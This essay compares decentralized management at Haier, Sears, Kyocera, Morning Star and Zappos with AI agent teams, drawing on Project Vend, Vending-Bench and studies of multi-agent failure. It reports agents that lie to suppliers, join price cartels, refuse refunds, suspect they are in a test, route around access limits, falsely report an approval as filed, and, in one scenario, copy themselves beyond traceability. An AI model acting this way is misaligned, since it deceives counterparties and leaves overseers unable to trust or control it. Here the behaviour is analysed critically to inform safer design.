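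Suppose the refrigerator unit can spend $30,000 on software that suggests recipes. Before that cost, the software would bring the refrigerator unit $20,000 in extra profit and the oven unit $40,000. The company would gain $30,000, but the refrigerator unit would lose $10,000, so it would not write the software.

Haier's answer was a contract that joins several microenterprises in an alliance around one customer need. Any microenterprise can propose an alliance, state what resources it needs and how it will reward those who supply them, and choose among the offers. The contract specifies each member's share of the profit. In the example, the two units could pool the $60,000, pay back the $30,000 cost and split the rest, $15,000 each. In the alliance that Sun helped start, the refrigerator makers also earn something when a customer buys an oven or hires a dietitian.

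Such a contract puts only part of a spillover into the account of the unit that causes it. A unit that receives a quarter of the pooled profit, for example, must add more than $400 to the pool to gain from $100 of extra work done at its own expense. The contract does nothing for units that are not members. The employees van der Lecq interviewed said they helped struggling partners as a matter of course, since training a replacement would delay everyone. But he writes for Corporate Rebels, a company that promotes this style of management, and he gives no figures for joint products before and after the contracts. This makes the interviews weak evidence of the contracts' effectiveness, though they are good evidence of how the contracts work.

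### Haier's results

The most favourable numbers for Haier come from a comparison with the American appliance maker Whirlpool. According to Frynas and colleagues, Haier's profit margin in 2005 was below 3–4%, against 6–8% for rivals such as Whirlpool. By 2015, one of Haier's two listed companies had a net margin of 5.7%, against Whirlpool's 3.9%. But the 2005 figure is an estimate for the whole Haier Group, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2015 figure for one listed company. Haier also cut its staff from more than 80,000 in 2012 to 60,000 in 2016, which could have raised margins under any structure. Frynas and colleagues say it was too early to judge the microenterprises, and they relied largely on interviews with senior executives, unit leaders and advisers.

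Haier's results look strong next to those of Whirlpool, which lost money in 2024, but ordinary next to those of its Chinese competitor Midea. In 2024 Haier Smart Home, the main listed company, earned about 18.7 billion yuan on revenue of 286 billion, a margin of 6.6%. Midea's margin was 9.4% and Gree's was about 17%, and neither company has broken itself into microenterprises. In the first half of 2025 Haier's revenue grew by about 10% and its profit by about 16%, while Midea's revenue grew by about 16% and its profit by about 25%. Air conditioners are more profitable than refrigerators and make up a larger share of both rivals' sales, so these figures don't show that Haier's structure hurts it. The safest reading is that a very large company can run this way for more than a decade and stay profitable.

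Haier's system has been hard to export. Frynas and colleagues found that in the United States, Haier formed larger units, employees belonged to several at once, and pay did not depend entirely on results. In Russia, only the top managers formed a microenterprise. Haier's foreign managers blamed employment law, which limits how much of a worker's pay can depend on profit. Even in China, more than 20,000 employees left in the ten years after 2005 because they did not accept the system, so the people who made it work were partly self-selected.

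### Sears after 2008

Separate profit accounts went badly at the American retailer Sears, where units shared shops, customers and a weekly advertising brochure, whereas Haier's units mostly make different appliances. The fullest description is in *At Sears, Eddie Lampert's Warring Divisions Model Adds to the Troubles* (Kimes, 2013), a Bloomberg Businessweek report based on interviews with more than 40 former executives.

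Eddie Lampert, a hedge fund manager, combined Sears with the discount chain Kmart in 2005. In January 2008 he announced that he would split the company into units for products, support functions, brands, real estate and online sales. There were more than 30 units, and about 40 by 2009. Progressive Grocer's *Sears Reorganizes Ops In Five Biz Units* described the plan at the time as giving each unit a leader, an advisory group of senior executives and a separate internal profit account. Units that wanted help from the computer or personnel departments had to sign formal agreements with them or hire outsiders. Lampert based executives' bonuses on a measure called business operating profit, which he calculated separately for each unit.

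Lampert argued to Kimes that decentralized systems "produce better information over time", and that separate accounts let him evaluate each part of the company. When executives close to him warned of rival factions, he compared Sears to a shopping street near his home, where each shop is run separately but visitors think of the street as one premium brand. The comparison leaves out that the Sears units, unlike shops on a street, shared sales staff.

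The apparel unit, for example, cut its floor staff to save money, because salespeople from other departments would cover the work. Its labour costs fell, but other units bore the cost without billing for it.

A plan to lower Kmart's food prices failed for the same reason. Kmart charged more than Walmart for goods such as milk and soda, and the company's researchers proposed a trial at several dozen stores. The unit heads agreed with the idea, but the trial needed $2 million, and none of them would give up operating profit to bring in shoppers who might spend their money in another department. The chief executive declined to lend the money.

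Kenmore, an appliance brand that only Sears sold, is a clear example of a transfer price problem. The appliances unit had to pay fees to the Kenmore unit, so it could make more money on outside brands such as LG, and it began giving those brands better positions in the stores. Suppose, for illustration, that a Kenmore washer earns Sears $120 before any internal fee and an LG washer earns $90. If the fee is $50, the appliances unit keeps $70 on the Kenmore and $90 on the LG. It therefore promotes the LG, and Sears earns $30 less on each customer who buys the LG instead because of the display. A similar fee stopped Sears's tool brand, Craftsman, from selling a tool with a battery from DieHard, another Sears brand.

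The advertising brochure was a test of whether a better internal price could settle such disputes. Marketing chiefs had been fighting over space in meetings that turned into screaming matches, and the brochure ended up with screwdrivers next to lingerie. Lampert's advisers then made the units bid for space. This reduced the fighting, but rich units could buy more pages than poor ones, whatever the space was worth to the company. In 2011 the sporting goods unit bought room on the cover of the Mother's Day issue for a minibike popular with young boys. The highest bidder's cover was not necessarily the one that would bring the most people into Sears stores, because most of the benefit from those visits went to other units.

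Alonso and colleagues' model would have predicted trouble here, since in that model central control works better when coordination matters a lot and managers care mainly about their own division. A department store needs a great deal of coordination, and the bonus formula made the managers care less about other divisions.

The structure probably did not cause Sears's decline, though it may have hastened it. Between the merger and 2013, sales fell from $49.1 billion to $39.9 billion and the share price dropped 64%. But profits had already fallen 45% by 2007, before the reorganization. Business Record's *Sears reorganizes after earnings fall*, published in January 2008, reported that sales at established stores had fallen in every quarter since the merger. Lampert also invested very little in the shops. In 2012 Sears spent less than 1% of its revenue on capital investment, compared with 2.8%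 at Walmart. A recession began as the new units started work, and shoppers were moving online. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018, and nobody can say how it would have done with its old structure.

The episodes are stronger evidence than the sales figures, because each one links a unit's account to a decision that hurt the company. They come mostly from former employees, some of whom may have held grudges. Sears told Kimes the units worked together when it made sense, but it did not dispute the Kenmore and DieHard examples. Its former finance chief said the structure allowed senior executives to settle conflicts. Other former executives said this often didn't happen because unit heads were afraid of Lampert.

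### Kyocera's accounts without bonuses

Kyocera, a Japanese maker of ceramics and electronics, has kept small profit-making units for decades without comparable infighting, at least by its own account. Its founder, Kazuo Inamori, called them amoebas because they split, merge and change shape. Each usually has five to fifty members, buys from the amoeba before it in the production process and sells to the next.

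Kyocera judges an amoeba by its value added per hour:

value added per hour = (sales − all costs except labour) ÷ hours worked

Suppose an amoeba that glazes ceramic parts sells $100,000 worth in a month, partly to customers and partly to other amoebas. It pays $30,000 for unglazed parts from another amoeba and $30,000 for glaze, electricity and its share of selling costs. That leaves $40,000 of added value, and its members worked 1,000 hours, so they added $40 an hour. If wages average $25 an hour, the amoeba has covered its wages and earned the company $15,000. The members can follow this calculation without training in accounting, and they can raise the hourly figure by selling more, wasting less or working fewer hours. When an amoeba has too little work, it can lend people to another one, which then counts their hours as its own.

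An amoeba that cared only about its value added per hour would still refuse some orders that are profitable for the company. Suppose the glazers can take another order that adds $6,000 of value and needs 200 more hours. The extra wages are $5,000, so the company would gain $1,000. But the amoeba's value added per hour would fall from $40 to about $38.30, because it would have added $46,000 in 1,200 hours.

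Kyocera has two protections against this kind of behaviour. First, it does not tie pay directly to an amoeba's hourly figure. A successful amoeba mainly receives praise, so a leader who bargains hard over the price of unglazed parts earns no extra pay for it. Second, Kyocera teaches employees to decide by what is right as a human being and to consider the whole company, a shared doctrine it calls the Kyocera Philosophy. To set prices, amoebas divide what the final customer pays among the stages of production. If they can't agree, a more senior manager who knows how much work each stage needs sets a fair price.

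It is hard to tell how much the doctrine adds, because Kyocera has used it together with the accounts and the flat pay for most of its history. The effects are also hard to separate in the best-known attempt to use the system at another company. Inamori took charge of Japan Airlines after its bankruptcy in 2010, introduced the doctrine and small-unit accounts, and returned the airline to profit. But its creditors also forgave more than 500 billion yen of debt, and it cut about a third of its jobs. The system does not protect Kyocera from bad investments, and the company's profit fell by about three-quarters in the year to March 2025.

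Haier and Sears combined profit accounts with rewards, but Kyocera gives its units the account and withholds most of the reward. An AI agent with a bank balance is in a similar position, except that the only doctrine shaping how it bargains comes from its training and prompt.

### Project Vend

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent named Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month. Claudius, a version of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, could search for suppliers, set prices and talk to customers on the office's messaging system. According to the prompt, as the programmer Simon Willison quoted it in *Project Vend*, Claudius's task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

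Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. This is the opposite of what happened at Sears. Claudius had a profit account and a clear instruction to make a profit, but it gave money away to the people it was talking to. Anthropic suspected that training Claudius to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests.

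For the second phase, in the second half of 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and stock, and opened shops in other offices. It also put another agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius, whose job was to define business goals and approve strategies, according to The Decoder. The shops became profitable, and weeks of negative margins mostly disappeared.

Seymour Cash, the artificial boss, probably deserves little of the credit. Anthropic reported that discounts fell by about 80% under Seymour Cash, but the boss approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic thought a procedural change had mattered more, which was requiring Claudius to look up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Claudius's account had always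 recorded its losses, but only after the sale, whereas the new procedure showed it the relevant cost before it made an offer.

A trial in the offices of the Wall Street Journal went worse, although it also had an AI chief executive. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters set out to manipulate it and talked it into giving away its stock. Few shops have customers who want to ruin them, but having a profit account did not protect the agent from these reporters.

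Andon Labs has since expanded the project to full-sized businesses, opening AI-run stores and cafes within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) relayed a local reporter's account that one shop had no customers and was losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence, and new shops run by people often lose money too.

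### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, that repeats the experiment with many models under the same rules. Each agent gets $500 and a vending machine and trades for one simulated year. It finds suppliers and negotiates by email, pays a $2 daily fee, and fails if it can't pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers ask for refunds. According to the prompt, the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. A second version, the Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location and scores each agent separately, so it resembles a firm of rival units.

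Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both the models' financial results and their conduct. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up.

| Model | Average final balance, running alone | Conduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
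| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. It emailed another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but failed to get. The new supplier matched that price, so the lie raised the balance. Most owners would not want their purchasing staff to do this, but the only measure in the prompt does not account for lying.

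The profit target alone can't explain such conduct, however. Every model had the same target, and the one with the highest balance told no lies. Under the same rules, Claude Opus 5 took part in cartels in every Arena game, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. That difference must come from how Anthropic trained them.

It is less clear whether better conduct reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Fable 5, a later model, went back to deceptive bargaining. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported price-fixing in 9 of Fable 5's 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. But Astra's result shows that a model can be honest and still reach a high balance, at least in this simulation. Models differ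 in so many ways that comparing their averages can't isolate the effect of honesty on earnings.

A simulation may also reveal less when the model recognizes it. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on the benchmark, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Throughout the simulated year, the model kept considering that it might be in a test, and it recalled details from the research paper on the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. A model that believes its suppliers are fictional may lie to them more readily than to real ones, or it may behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Opus 5 results do not prove that the model would act the same way in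 a live business.

### Agents that chose their own business

In all these tests, someone else had decided that the agent would run a shop. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, let agents choose their own business and gave them real money to run it. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website, and no human help. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that a customer could not get from a chatbot. The agents were therefore given a limited set of choices and judged by profit within those limits.

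The agents chose ideas such as same-day funeral programmes and Christmas letters or messages. All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything because it spent the least, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Over 77 hours, a profit account mostly measures how little an agent spends, since almost any business has to pay for its website and advertising before customers arrive. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the agents chose good businesses, but it shows that the ranking of goals can depend on when someone reads the account.

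### What the account does for an agent without pay

For the leader of a Haier microenterprise, a profit account is a measure of success, a limit on spending and a source of income. For an agent, it is only a measure and a limit. The agent loses nothing when the balance reaches zero, and the word "bankrupt" in Claudius's prompt was just another instruction. How strongly an agent pursues profit depends on its training and on how the prompt describes the goal. Claudius pursued it too weakly, while several of the Vending-Bench models went further than most owners would have allowed.

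Firms pay people on their own unit's results partly because a share in a large company's profit is too small to change what anyone does. If Sears had paid the head of appliances on the whole company's profit, a better Kenmore display would have made almost no difference to the bonus. An agent doesn't need a bonus, so a company can instruct it to maximize the profit of the whole firm. In the sorting-centre example, an agent instructed this way keeps the parcels in-house if it knows the true extra cost is $2, whatever the internal price is.

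It still needs the $2 figure. If that figure comes from another agent whose prompt tells it to maximize the sorting centre's own balance, that agent has the same reason to exaggerate as the centre's human manager. A developer who gives each agent a separate balance to maximize recreates Sears's problem without getting the extra effort that Sears's bonuses were supposed to produce. It is better to keep separate accounts, so that people can see which agent is losing money, but leave the separate targets out of the prompts.

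The spending limit transfers well if software enforces it. A debit card loaded with $1,000 caps an agent's spending at $1,000 even when the agent has misread everything else, and none of the 15 real businesses could lose more than that through its card. But the limit covers only money that leaves the account. An agent with a healthy balance can still sign a contract that costs $50,000 next year or tell a supplier something false.

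The measure also leaves out future costs. Under the Vending-Bench prompt, potential profits the agent has not yet realized do not count. An agent running a parcel depot under that rule could skip the vans' December service to save $8,000, even if this led to $20,000 in repairs in the spring. A human manager who expects to be there in the spring has some reason to pay for the service. To give the agent a similar reason, the company's accountants would have to enter the $20,000 as a cost in December, which they can do only for harms they have thought of.

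## Written roles and agreements in place of managers

A profit account includes only the harms that somebody has priced. Some self-managing organizations rely on written commitments instead. If a depot has agreed to have its vans at the sorting centre by 4 a.m., nobody has to work out what a late van costs the centre. Morning Star, the tomato processor, uses personal agreements between colleagues, and firms that adopt the Holacracy system write down the purpose and duties of every role.

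### A letter at Morning Star

Every Morning Star employee writes a Colleague Letter of Understanding and renegotiates it at least once a year. Management Innovation eXchange's *Meet the Winners*, an account by Morning Star's own staff, lists its five parts. Suppose a mechanic looks after the evaporators that boil tomato juice down to paste. Her letter might contain:

- a personal mission, such as keeping the evaporators running throughout the harvest
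- activities, such as inspecting every pump each week
- measures of success, which the company calls steppingstones, such as hours lost to breakdowns
- the time she will give to this work
- the colleagues to whom she makes these commitments

Those colleagues sign the letter if they agree with it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the mechanic initiates her own goal, and the people who depend on her ratify it and monitor the results. Lake Tahoe News' *Some offices have done away with managers* (2014), which draws on a 2011 case study by the management writer Gary Hamel, reports that an employee who needs expensive equipment to fulfil a letter can buy it without asking permission. About 3,000 letters were in force at the time.

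Suppose the evaporators fail twice in August and the packing line stands idle. The colleague who runs the line has to raise this directly with the mechanic, because neither of them has a manager. According to Hamel, if they can't agree, they pick a mediator they both trust, and then a panel of six colleagues hears the case. If either worker still objects, the company's president makes a binding decision, though disputes rarely get that far. Elected committees also set pay, so a mechanic who keeps breaking her promises may earn less.

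Paper letters worked less well as the company grew. People who dealt with a dozen colleagues forgot what the letters contained, and yearly revisions were too infrequent. When responsibility for a job was unclear, somebody often did it instead of raising it with the person who had promised to do it. In 2007 Morning Star moved the letters into software that lets employees read each other's letters and revise their own as often as daily.

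Morning Star's staff give an example of how this helped. An employee received an email asking him to fix a customer's problem. He was about to reply that this was the sender's job, but he checked the sender's letter and found that it wasn't. He then searched the other letters for a colleague whose mission was close to the task, and that colleague added the work to his own letter. The customer got help because all three employees did something that no letter required.

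Letters can also leave gaps that nobody notices, because each one records what a few people want from each other, and nothing guarantees that together they cover everything the factory needs. Morning Star's staff acknowledged this and planned a map of the company's processes from which employees could pick their duties. Purchasing was one such gap, and it could lose the company money even if every buyer kept every promise. According to Reinventing Organizations Wiki's *Morning Star*, employees who bought supplies separately lost volume discounts and created extra safety paperwork, until a worker offered to walk around the plant once a quarter and coordinate the orders.

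### Roles and circles under Holacracy

Brian Robertson developed Holacracy at his software company, Ternary, and turned it into a written constitution that other firms can adopt. Employees hold roles instead of jobs. A role has a purpose and a list of accountabilities, which are ongoing duties that others can expect its holder to perform. At the parcel company, a route planner's purpose might be "parcels arrive on the promised day", and one accountability might be publishing the next day's routes by 6 p.m. Related roles form a circle, and one person can hold roles in several circles. Each circle has a "lead link", who replaces the manager but can't order anyone to do anything.

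Holacracy uses information technology to combine high decentralization with high formalization (Wurm, Mendling and colleagues, 2024). It gives people broad freedom within their roles by default. *Management Changes at Medium* (Reingold, 2016) quotes Robertson as saying that a person with a role may do anything that makes sense to get the job done "unless there is an explicit rule against it".

In a governance meeting, any member of a circle can propose a change to the roles and rules, such as moving an accountability from one role to another or adding a policy. Under Holacracy, members discuss a proposal but do not vote on it. According to the blog Prax Americana, it passes unless someone can make a reasoned argument against it, and one test is whether the idea is "safe enough to try". At Zappos, an employee wanted to bring dogs to the office. Reingold (2016) reports in *How a Radical Shift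 Left Zappos Reeling* that under the old system anyone could have blocked this by citing allergies or a fear of dogs. Under the new one, the proposal passed even though the chief executive, Tony Hsieh, opposed it. Zappos then allowed dogs that had passed a behavioural test, but kept them out of some areas.

This procedure puts the burden on the person who objects, which makes sense if the decision is easy to reverse, as it was with the dogs at Zappos. It is riskier for a decision such as closing a warehouse, where the harm may appear only after it is too late to reverse it. Zappos's chief of staff offered the dogs as her example of something that could not have happened without Holacracy, so the example is weak evidence about larger decisions.

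### Zappos from 2013 to 2020

Hsieh adopted Holacracy because output per employee had fallen as Zappos grew. He had read that when a city doubles in size, productivity per resident rises by 15%, and he thought a company without central planning might achieve something similar. The human resources department adopted it first, in early 2013. Lee and Edmondson report that two years later the average employee had gone from one role to 7.4. They attribute this mostly to more detailed definitions of the work, not to a large increase in the work.

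In March 2015 Hsieh announced that Zappos would have no people managers from the end of April, and offered generous severance to anyone who wanted to leave. Snyder (2015), in *Holacracy and 3 of the most unusual management practices around*, reported that 14% of the staff accepted. Most later reports gave 18%, because another 50 people took a second offer after the first round, for a total of 260 (French, 2016, *Zappos’ Weird Management Style Is Costing It More Employees*). According to Reingold, a further 11% left without severance, so Zappos lost 29% of its staff in about a year.

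These numbers don't measure how many people disliked Holacracy, because some probably left for the money, and Zappos was also changing its sales strategy and moving its website onto Amazon's software. Those who stayed were not very happy either. Zappos's scores in Fortune's employee survey fell on 48 of 58 questions, and one of the worst results was on whether management had a clear view of where the company was going. Hsieh, however, said that operating profit was the highest ever.

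Zappos then added an internal market. *Zappos's Evolution* (Minnaar, 2021) describes how teams began to run their own profit accounts from March 2017, in the style of Haier's microenterprises. From 2018 they earned their budgets by selling services to each other under written agreements. The developers, for example, charged the merchandising team for putting its goods on the website. In 2019 the company's leaders required each team to respect Zappos's values, give customers the best possible service and keep its own finances healthy. Within those three constraints, a team could go into any business it liked. Teams therefore had more freedom to choose what to pursue than their roles under Holacracy had given them, but only the financial constraint came with a number that everyone could read in the accounts.

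In 2020 Quartz reported that Zappos had brought back managers and dropped its rigid meetings, while keeping the circles and the internal market. John Bunch, who had helped lead the change to Holacracy, had said that Zappos ran into "big challenges" in its business metrics and wanted employees to pay attention to customers again. Zappos's executives declined to be interviewed, so it isn't clear which metrics had worsened or whether Holacracy was the cause.

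### Priorities and budgets

A Zappos employee could look up who was responsible for a task, but not which of two tasks mattered more. An employee with 7.4 roles and a 40-hour week has about five and a half hours for each. Suppose one of her roles is photographing new shoes, another is handling returns, and she is behind on both. Each role has a purpose, but neither ranks above the other. When she picks one, she decides whether the company puts new sales or existing customers first.

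Zappos tried to solve this by giving each employee 100 "people points" to divide among circles. Some employees told Reingold that lead links would not always approve as many points as the employees needed. People who could not place their points might end up on "the Beach", where coaches talked with them about their passions. Zappos later gave people in this position two weeks to join another circle or leave the company. Although lead links couldn't give orders, they could refuse to have someone in their circle, which gave them considerable real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. In a ten-person meeting that Reingold watched by video, the lead link did almost all the talking and kept making requests until someone agreed to take on each task.

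Budgets were an even larger gap. Minnaar quotes Hsieh complaining that budgets and headcount still came "from the top down". A circle could rewrite a role's purpose in a governance meeting, but it couldn't pay for the new purpose unless someone above it provided the money. Holacracy also had no method for setting pay, so Zappos invented a system of skill badges.

Zappos tried to settle priorities with prices through its internal market, which combined written agreements with profit accounts, as Haier's joint contracts do. But the sorting-centre problem applies to such a market too, because a team that earns its budget from other teams will work on whatever they pay for, which may not be what the company needs most.

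### Keeping written authority alive

Medium, a publishing website, used Holacracy from 2012 to 2016. Its head of operations, Andy Doyle, wrote that the company was leaving because the system had become "a small but persistent tax" on people's effectiveness and their sense of connection to each other, not because it had failed. He also wrote that agreeing on large projects across several functions took a long time, and that spelling out responsibilities in detail had discouraged initiative and shared ownership. Doyle's post is one executive's explanation, and Medium published no measurements with it.

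Michael Lee, who defined the self-managing organization with Edmondson, later studied where the effort goes in such an organization. For *Enacting Decentralized Authority* (Lee, 2024), he followed an American company for 18 months, starting six weeks after it adopted Holacracy. The company, which he calls CashCo, makes hardware for handling physical and digital money. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, he spent a week there every month for half a year, then visited every other month, and watched meetings remotely between visits.

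Lee found that employees kept treating former managers as if they were still in charge. They hesitated to make decisions, and the former managers were reluctant to let them. Authority moved to the new role-holders when people kept the limits of each role explicit and up to date, referred back to them in daily work, and treated authority as belonging to the role rather than the person. These practices were hard to keep up because they took thought, emotional effort and time. We can't tell from one company how often decentralization fails for this reason, but something similar seems to have happened at Zappos, where a former sales planner told Reingold that old managers had tried to rebuild their power inside the new structure.

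### Role prompts and failures in agent teams

An AI agent's prompt serves much the same purpose as a Morning Star letter, but nobody negotiates it. A developer or a coordinator agent writes the prompt, and the process has no step for the worker agent to point out that the measures are wrong or that two duties conflict.

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues ran seven open-source frameworks for building agent teams on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Human experts read 150 of the resulting records without a fixed list of errors and grouped the failures they saw into 14 kinds. The experts' labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then used these 14 kinds to label 1,642 records.

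| Category | Share of failures | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task specification |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking the result wrongly, incompletely or not at all, or stopping too early |

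Disobeying a role made up only 1.5% of the agents' failures, compared with 6.8% for acting on an unclear instruction instead of asking about it. The comparison is rough because the shares depend on how the researchers defined the categories, but it suggests that stricter role descriptions would have prevented few failures.

Each framework failed on between 41% and 86.7% of its tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) repeats these as failure rates "in production", but Cemri and colleagues measured research frameworks on test tasks, with models from 2024 and early 2025 such as GPT-4o. Current models would do much better on the same tasks. Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough, because organizations of capable people also fail when badly structured. More recent studies give this some support.

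### One objective, several readings

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe work by Acharya (2026) on cooperating agents that come to interpret a shared objective inconsistently when they have no common description of the process. Agents write to each other in natural language, so the meaning can shift a little at each exchange without an obvious error, whereas ordinary software components use a fixed message format that usually makes a wrong message easy to detect. If the parcel company wants to "keep customers informed about delays", a coordinator might pass this on as "notify customers of every delay", and a customer could then get eleven text messages while the delivery van is stuck in traffic.

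Small changes in wording measurably affect agents' answers. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested agents built on ten models with about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Some variants reworded the question without changing its meaning, while others changed only the order or formatting or added distracting text. Rewording made the agents' answers inconsistent more often, by 19.7 percentage points, or 11.1 points with the Qwen family of models excluded. The first action usually stayed the same, and the reasoning began to diverge at the second step, so a manager who checks only that two agents start in the same way could miss the difference. This sensitivity to wording matters for agent teams because a coordinator rewords the user's instruction whenever it hands out part of the work.

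Using different models adds to the problem. *Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication Through API Retrieval and Ranking* (2026) reports that models given the same tasks and tools often disagree about which tools are relevant. In three of the four tasks in *CollabSim* (2026), agents agreed more about the state of the task than about what their partners intended. The gap was only about 0.05 on the agreement score, however, even when agents held private information.

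Agents can misunderstand each other even when their objective is perfectly clear. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) used a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, see everyone's cards but their own, and give each other limited hints. Most failures arose because agents assumed conventions that their partners did not share. For example, one player may hint at a card to mean "play this", while the other takes it to mean "keep this". A company can prevent such failures by writing its conventions down, provided someone notices which ones need writing.

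### Rules that agents reread and gaps they leave

Written rules take up far less of an agent's time than a person's, so much of what made Holacracy tiresome at Medium and Zappos would be little burden to a team of agents. Quartz counted 4,700 roles at Zappos. If each had a 60-word description, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 19 hours to read them all. An agent could read them in minutes, and could look up the relevant ones before every decision without getting tired. An agent also has no memory of who used to be the boss, so one of the main difficulties at CashCo should not arise unless the prompts reintroduce it.

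People, however, rely on more than the written description when they fill a role. *Holding the Question*, an early article on Holacracy in Integral Leadership Review, describes how its writers' organization already had working answers to questions such as who decides what before anyone had discussed them. Agents may lack those answers, and current models don't reliably look for them.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private files and could usually look up the others in a directory. Agents often contacted nobody unless the task mentioned that a colleague held a missing document. An agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided", although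 it could have messaged the agent that had it. By contrast, the Morning Star employee with the puzzling email searched his colleagues' letters for someone who could help.

Agreements between agents went wrong too. Two parties to one contract sometimes filed records that did not match, and the messaging system did not compare them. The agents that succeeded checked the text with each other line by line before filing. In one negotiation, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent could not find the approval where it should have been. Other agents acted on approvals that had expired. Even matching records did not guarantee a good agreement. Of 175 valid contracts, 73 could have been changed to make at least one side better off without making the other worse off. Shekkizhar and colleagues chose the scenarios to expose failures and relied partly on automated labels, so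 their study shows that current models make these mistakes but not how often they would in ordinary use.

Some agents in the same study did not stick to the text. When they could not reach a goal, they looked for ways around their limits, for instance by finding another route to the web when their access was restricted. Robertson's default rule, which allows anything that isn't forbidden, is therefore a bad one for agents. A human route planner working under that rule still won't tell drivers to park in an ambulance bay, but with an agent, the company would be relying on training to supply every rule it forgot to write.

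The parcel company could reverse the default for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and list the ones the agent may take. It could also tell the agent whom to ask when a task needs something outside its role. The evidence that agents contact colleagues when the wording points them there suggests this would help. The company could rank the agent's duties too, which Zappos's role descriptions did not do, so that the agent knows whether to put protecting parcels or delivering them quickly first when it can't do both. None of these measures covers a gap that nobody has noticed, like the separate orders at Morning Star. To find such gaps, someone has to compare the roles with the work the company needs done. An agent could do much of this if its role included it.

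### Who answers for an agent's promise

A Morning Star letter works partly because its signer will probably be there next season and has pay and a reputation to lose. The parcel company's route-planning agent might agree with the sorting centre's agent that vans will arrive by 4 a.m. for the next month. If a developer switches to a new model or clears the route-planning agent's memory ten days later, the vans may start arriving at 5 a.m. unless someone has stored the agreement where the route-planning agent will read it.

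Holacracy's approach suits agents better than personal letters do, because a duty that belongs to a role remains when the role's holder leaves. The parcel company could keep every agreement in a file for the route-planning role and give that file to whichever agent fills the role.

Copies of an agent are harder to manage through written roles. If two copies of a purchasing agent see the same $10,000 in the budget, and each orders $10,000 worth of packaging from a different supplier, both orders look valid and the company may owe $20,000. Software that sets the money aside before an order goes out would prevent this, but a better description of the role would not, because both copies followed the existing one.

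The suppliers also need to know who will pay, which today is usually the company that uses the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who got wrong information about a bereavement discount from the airline's website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

This answer depends on being able to trace an action to a company or person. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call such a link "thin" identity and imagine a case where the link fails. A user lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with agents from other developers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the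 connection.

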